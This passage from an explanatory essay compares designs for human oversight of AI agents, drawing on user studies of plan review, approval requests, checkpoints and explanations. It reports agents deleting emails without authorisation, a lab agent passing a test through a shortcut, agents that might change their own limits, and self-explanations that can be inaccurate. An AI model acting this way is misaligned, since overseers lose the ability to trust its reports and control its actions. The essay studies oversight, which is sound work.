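The currency plan also shows how a plausible plan can mislead people. Without edits, it never produced the right result, yet 80% to 89% of participants who couldn't edit it said they trusted it to work. One participant commented, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

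He et al. also count trust in a plan for paying off a credit card as misplaced, because the plan had flaws. But the agent reached the right result at least 72% of the time when nobody edited the plan, so trusting it was fairly reasonable. The currency task is a clearer example of misplaced trust.

A good plan doesn't guarantee good execution, either. Of the 717 runs in which the plan received the top rating, 235 (33%) still ended with a wrong result. Nearly half of these failures came from a wrong detail in a command, and nearly half came from the agent not producing a valid command. Plan review can't restore motor control over such errors. Current agents presumably make fewer of them, but they may also write more convincing plans, so it is unclear whether people would now find bad plans easier to spot.

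### Questions that bring out hidden choices

Kumar and colleagues' experiment, which used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, suggests that the agent's questions mattered more than people's edits. Each of the 24 participants did one task with the planning mode and a similar one with an agent that started work immediately. They either made a household budget and a schedule or used data to choose a holiday and a film.

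People answered 88 of the planning agent's 99 questions. They stated 44% of their requirements in those answers and 14% after seeing the agent's changes to the spreadsheet. With the agent that started immediately, they stated 41% after seeing its changes.

The planning agent's questions increased rational control because people made choices before the agent did. On the storage job, the question "How many backup copies do you need?" would have led the supervisor to weigh the safety of the files against the designers' convenience. If a user left a question unanswered, the planning agent had instructions to make an assumption and state it in the plan. Those assumptions could be the most useful part of the plan for a supervisor to read.

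People took an average of 10.4 minutes with the planning mode and 8.8 without it, although they spent fewer turns refining the result when they used it. The finished spreadsheets had much the same features with either agent, and people were about equally satisfied. The experiment shows that planning changed the point at which people gave information, but not that it improved the outcome.

Only 2 of the 24 participants edited the plan directly in its panel, but 14 praised the ability to do so. An editor can give people real control, not just a feeling of it, even if they don't use it, as a stop button does when nothing goes wrong. Ten participants did change the first plan, either in the panel or by sending a message.

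We can't tell from their praise whether they would have recognised a bad step. In He and colleagues' experiment, 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans changed at least one, probably because the researchers had trained them to do so and paid a bonus for good plans. But the average quality of the plans fell slightly, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale, so the ability to edit plans and a reason to do so weren't enough to make people good at finding mistakes.

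Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that their tutorial demonstrated the planning features, which may have led people to value them more. Their employer has since released the planning mode in its Excel assistant.

### Do more approval requests give more control?

Each approval request gives the supervisor another chance to stop a harmful action, but more requests do not necessarily give her more control, because she is unlikely to read the two-hundredth as carefully as the first.

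In He and colleagues' experiment, when people could not edit the plan, those who checked every action did no better on average than those who checked none (53% and 54% correct). Among people who had edited the plan, those who checked actions got 56% correct and those who did not got 47%, but there was no consistent benefit across the tasks. Checking also took more effort. The people with no involvement were the most confident, although they could not change anything.

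Some people also find they want fewer requests than they thought. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), 14 participants designed their own agent interfaces. One made the agent ask for a lot of input to know "exactly what the agent is going to do", but later decided this was too much work for the user. This is a single case, but it fits the evidence on approval fatigue.

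Even keeping a supervisor's attention on the task may not be enough. Pagliari and colleagues cite a driving study in which reminders got people to hold the wheel and watch the road, but they still failed to stop the car from hitting an object. A supervisor who answers every request promptly could likewise be looking at the screen without being ready to act.

The alternative is to ask only about risky actions. Suppose the storage agent wants to take 200 actions a day, of which 2 are harmful. A program flags 84% of the harmful ones, about the same share as the detector in the group-chat experiment, and 5% of the harmless ones. The supervisor then receives about 12 requests a day:

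(0.84 × 2) + (0.05 × 198) ≈ 11.6

If she stops 70% of the harmful actions she sees, she stops about 1.2 a day. If she reviewed all 200 requests just as carefully, she would stop 1.4. But if the extra requests made her less careful and she caught fewer than 59% of the harmful ones (0.84 × 0.70 ≈ 0.59), she would stop more by reviewing only 12, and Anthropic's testers caught far fewer than 59%.

The shorter list also takes about 3 minutes a day instead of 50. She could spend a full minute on each of the 12, check who is using the folder, and still save most of that time.

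The comparison assumes that the program's mistakes don't matter more than hers. If the actions it misses are the most harmful ones, she might be better off reading everything. She couldn't rely on feeling in control to tell whether this was happening, since selective requests made people in the group-chat experiment feel more in control without clearly helping them to recognise leaks.

More approval requests give a supervisor more control only while she has the time and information to judge each one. Beyond that point, additional requests mainly create a record that she approved the action.

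### Checkpoints and explanations

A checkpoint before each stage of the job could let the supervisor notice that the agent has lost an instruction, which she couldn't learn from an approved plan or a list of risky commands. At each checkpoint, the agent would write down the goal, the constraints it is following and any changes since she last approved the plan. If "leave finance's folders alone" is missing, she can restore it before the next stage begins.

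The email inbox experiment gives some reason to expect this to work, since repeating the instruction more than halved the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions. But the user supplied the instruction in that experiment, while the agent supplies it at a checkpoint, so the supervisor needs to compare the agent's statement with her original text. Some unauthorised deletions also still occurred, which shows that an agent can break an instruction even after receiving it again.

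Reading checkpoints for ten minutes a day takes five hours over thirty days. The agent could instead stop only before changing what the company gives up, such as a backup copy, but then it has to judge which changes matter.

Explanations are another way to keep the supervisor informed. Pagliari and colleagues propose that an AI system should communicate its proximal and distal intentions. The storage agent might write, "I'm going to remove the third backup copy of the photo archive to save $1,200 of the $2,000 target." The first half would help her judge the action against its circumstances, and the second half against the goal.

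Pagliari and colleagues expect such explanations to strengthen the operator's sense of agency and so make the system more acceptable to her. Their paper is a review and a proposal, so it doesn't test these effects. They acknowledge that creating an illusion of control raises ethical questions, and that these should be weighed against benefits such as keeping the operator engaged.

A supervisor who feels in control might watch the agent more closely. In cited research, people monitored events under their own control more effectively than other events. But if an explanation makes her accept a bad plan, she has less control than before. The explanation "I'm optimising redundancy to reach your savings target" also gives a near and a distant intention, and it sounds more reassuring than the sentence about the backup copy, but it leaves out the fact she needs.

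The explanation might also be wrong. Passi and Singh warn that a model's account of its own reasoning can be incomplete or inaccurate, and that this can be hard to detect. Researchers could find out which effect is larger by giving supervisors good and bad plans, with and without explanations. Explanations improve control if they lead supervisors to reject more of the bad plans and no more of the good ones. If supervisors approve more plans of both kinds, the explanations only make them feel better about approving.

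### Deciding what to delegate

A supervisor can also keep control of a task by not giving it to an agent. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) proposes cues to help supervisors decide whether to delegate a task. The cues come from Chatbot Arena, a dataset in which people compared answers from two language models and chose the better one or declared a tie.

Gu sorts the requests into 30 types by the similarity of their wording. For each type, Gu calculates each model's win rate, which is the share of its comparisons that it won. Gu also calculates the type's tie rate, the share of all comparisons that ended in a tie, and treats it as a sign of uncertainty. When a new request arrives, the system shows the user which type it seems to be and lets her correct this. It chooses the model with the highest win rate for that type. If the tie rate is above a set threshold, the system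 adds a safeguard, such as a clarifying question or a second model that checks the work. It then gives the user the reasons for its choice and keeps a record.

Knowing the type of request helped to predict which model people would prefer and how difficult the request was. That is some evidence that the types are meaningful, but not that people would delegate better with the cues. A high tie rate is also an odd warning sign, because two models that both do an easy task perfectly will often tie. The cue also depends on the wording of the request, so "delete the old logs" would get the same cue whether or not finance was using the logs. At best, such cues help with rational control before the job starts.

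Other interfaces let people act or delegate as they go. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) had 73 students do 16 tasks on a website, such as editing posts and deleting users. One group worked by hand, another could also ask an AI assistant, and a third was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

People who can do a task by hand keep motor control over it. The students who relied on the assistant clicked less than those without one, an average of 5.7 times compared with 10, but they didn't finish significantly faster.

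Dizon and colleagues found no sign that students kept risky tasks for themselves. The students sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages for a deletion and 0.25 for an update, and the differences between types of task weren't statistically significant. About half of the variation in how much they used the assistant came from differences between individual students.

Dizon and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't rely on users to be cautious. They recommend confirmations, previews and reversible operations whenever the assistant acts, though they didn't test these. People may be more cautious with their own files, because the students had little to lose on an experimental website and the number of messages they sent doesn't show how carefully they wrote them. But the recommendation makes sense even if only some users aren't cautious.

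The website also usually opened the changed page after the assistant completed an action, so students could see the result for themselves. A storage agent could open the affected folder in the same way, so the supervisor wouldn't have to rely on the agent's report.

### Steering, monitoring and auditing in a laboratory

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four components: knowing what the agent can and can't do, observing its actions, controlling what it may do, and intervening in time when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three. In the systems they observed, developers concentrated on intervention and sometimes on control, partly because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than giving people a usable account of the agent's work.

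The fieldwork in the computational biology laboratory shows how this affects oversight before, during and after a run. Before a run, people steer the agent by setting its limits and giving it guidance. Steering can restore rational control, but it fails when people don't foresee what will go wrong. If they try to foresee everything, they end up doing the agent's work. The project's head worried that a detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that the agent would only assemble a method the scientists had already worked out.

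Monitoring the agent during a run mainly supports situational control. It fails when there is too much information to interpret or the information changes too fast. The laboratory doesn't watch its agents continuously, but one of its checks suggests what a live display could show.

The task was to classify when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. Ryo, the lead researcher, plotted the positions of a left and a right leg on the same graph. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines didn't alternate, something had already gone wrong, and Ryo could see this without reading any code. He could also see, on a graph of the leg's speed, the cutoff below which the leg counted as on the ground.

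The storage supervisor could use a graph of the number of files in the tax folder, which should never fall. Like Ryo's plot, the graph would reveal only some errors. The lines in his plot would still alternate if every label were one frame late, and her graph would stay level if the agent replaced ten tax records with ten empty files.

People can audit the work after a run. The agent's answer had passed the test, so only an audit revealed its single-fly shortcut. Some developers in Dhanorkar and Passi's interviews treated passed tests as a guarantee that code was correct, so they could miss a shortcut like this.

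Auditing fails when the records are too long and scattered for anyone to reconstruct what happened, and it comes too late to prevent permanent harm. Passi and Singh suggest letting users click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it. They also recommend that organisations give supervisors the time, training and authority to act on what they find. These recommendations come from close observation in the field, which shows how oversight can fail. The study did not compare designs, so it does not show how much each remedy would help.

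### The designs compared

| Design | Kind of control it can restore | Evidence | Main cost | When it gives little more than a feeling of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | Motor; rational if they protect a commitment | Cases from Sakana AI and Kumar and colleagues | Someone has to foresee the problem | The agent can change the limit |
| Stop button | Motor | The supervisor has to time it herself | Very little until she uses it | She learns of the problem too late |
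| Undo | Motor; some situational and rational | Follows from the longer time for correction | Storage for old versions | The harm has spread beyond the files |
| Preview of the next action | Situational | Better performance and acceptance in Le Goff and colleagues' experiments | Waiting time | It leaves no time to act |
| Approval requests triggered by risk | Motor and situational | More felt control in the group-chat experiment, but no clear gain in oversight | A few interruptions | The detector misses the risk |
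| Plan review | Rational | Mixed results for He and colleagues; earlier choices for Kumar and colleagues | Time and mental effort at the start | The plan is plausible but wrong |
| Checkpoints | Rational | Fewer unauthorised deletions after a repeated instruction | Reading time | The agent restates a rule and breaks it |
| Explanations of intentions | Situational and rational | A proposal by Pagliari and colleagues | Reading time | They leave out what the company gives up |
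| Delegation cues | Rational, before the job | Gu's predictions of people's preferences | Very little | The supervisor treats a cue as a guarantee |
| Choice of acting or delegating | Motor, over the tasks she keeps | Fewer clicks but no clear time saving for Dizon and colleagues | She has to stay in practice | She could no longer do the task herself |

A combination of designs could, with fairly little effort, protect both the audit and the tax records while letting the supervisor choose between backups and photographs. No single design in the table would do all of this. The company could block deletions in the tax folder, lock any folder that finance is reading, and keep deleted files for 30 days. The supervisor could spend 20 minutes on the agent's questions and plan, then answer 12 risk-triggered requests a day.

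Over 20 working days, that would take her about 80 minutes, compared with 16 hours and 40 minutes for 200 requests a day. Daily ten-minute checkpoints would add 3 hours and 20 minutes, but they are the part of the arrangement most likely to reveal that the agent has changed its plan. She could spend some of the time saved finding out how her colleagues use the storage, which she needs to know to judge the plan.
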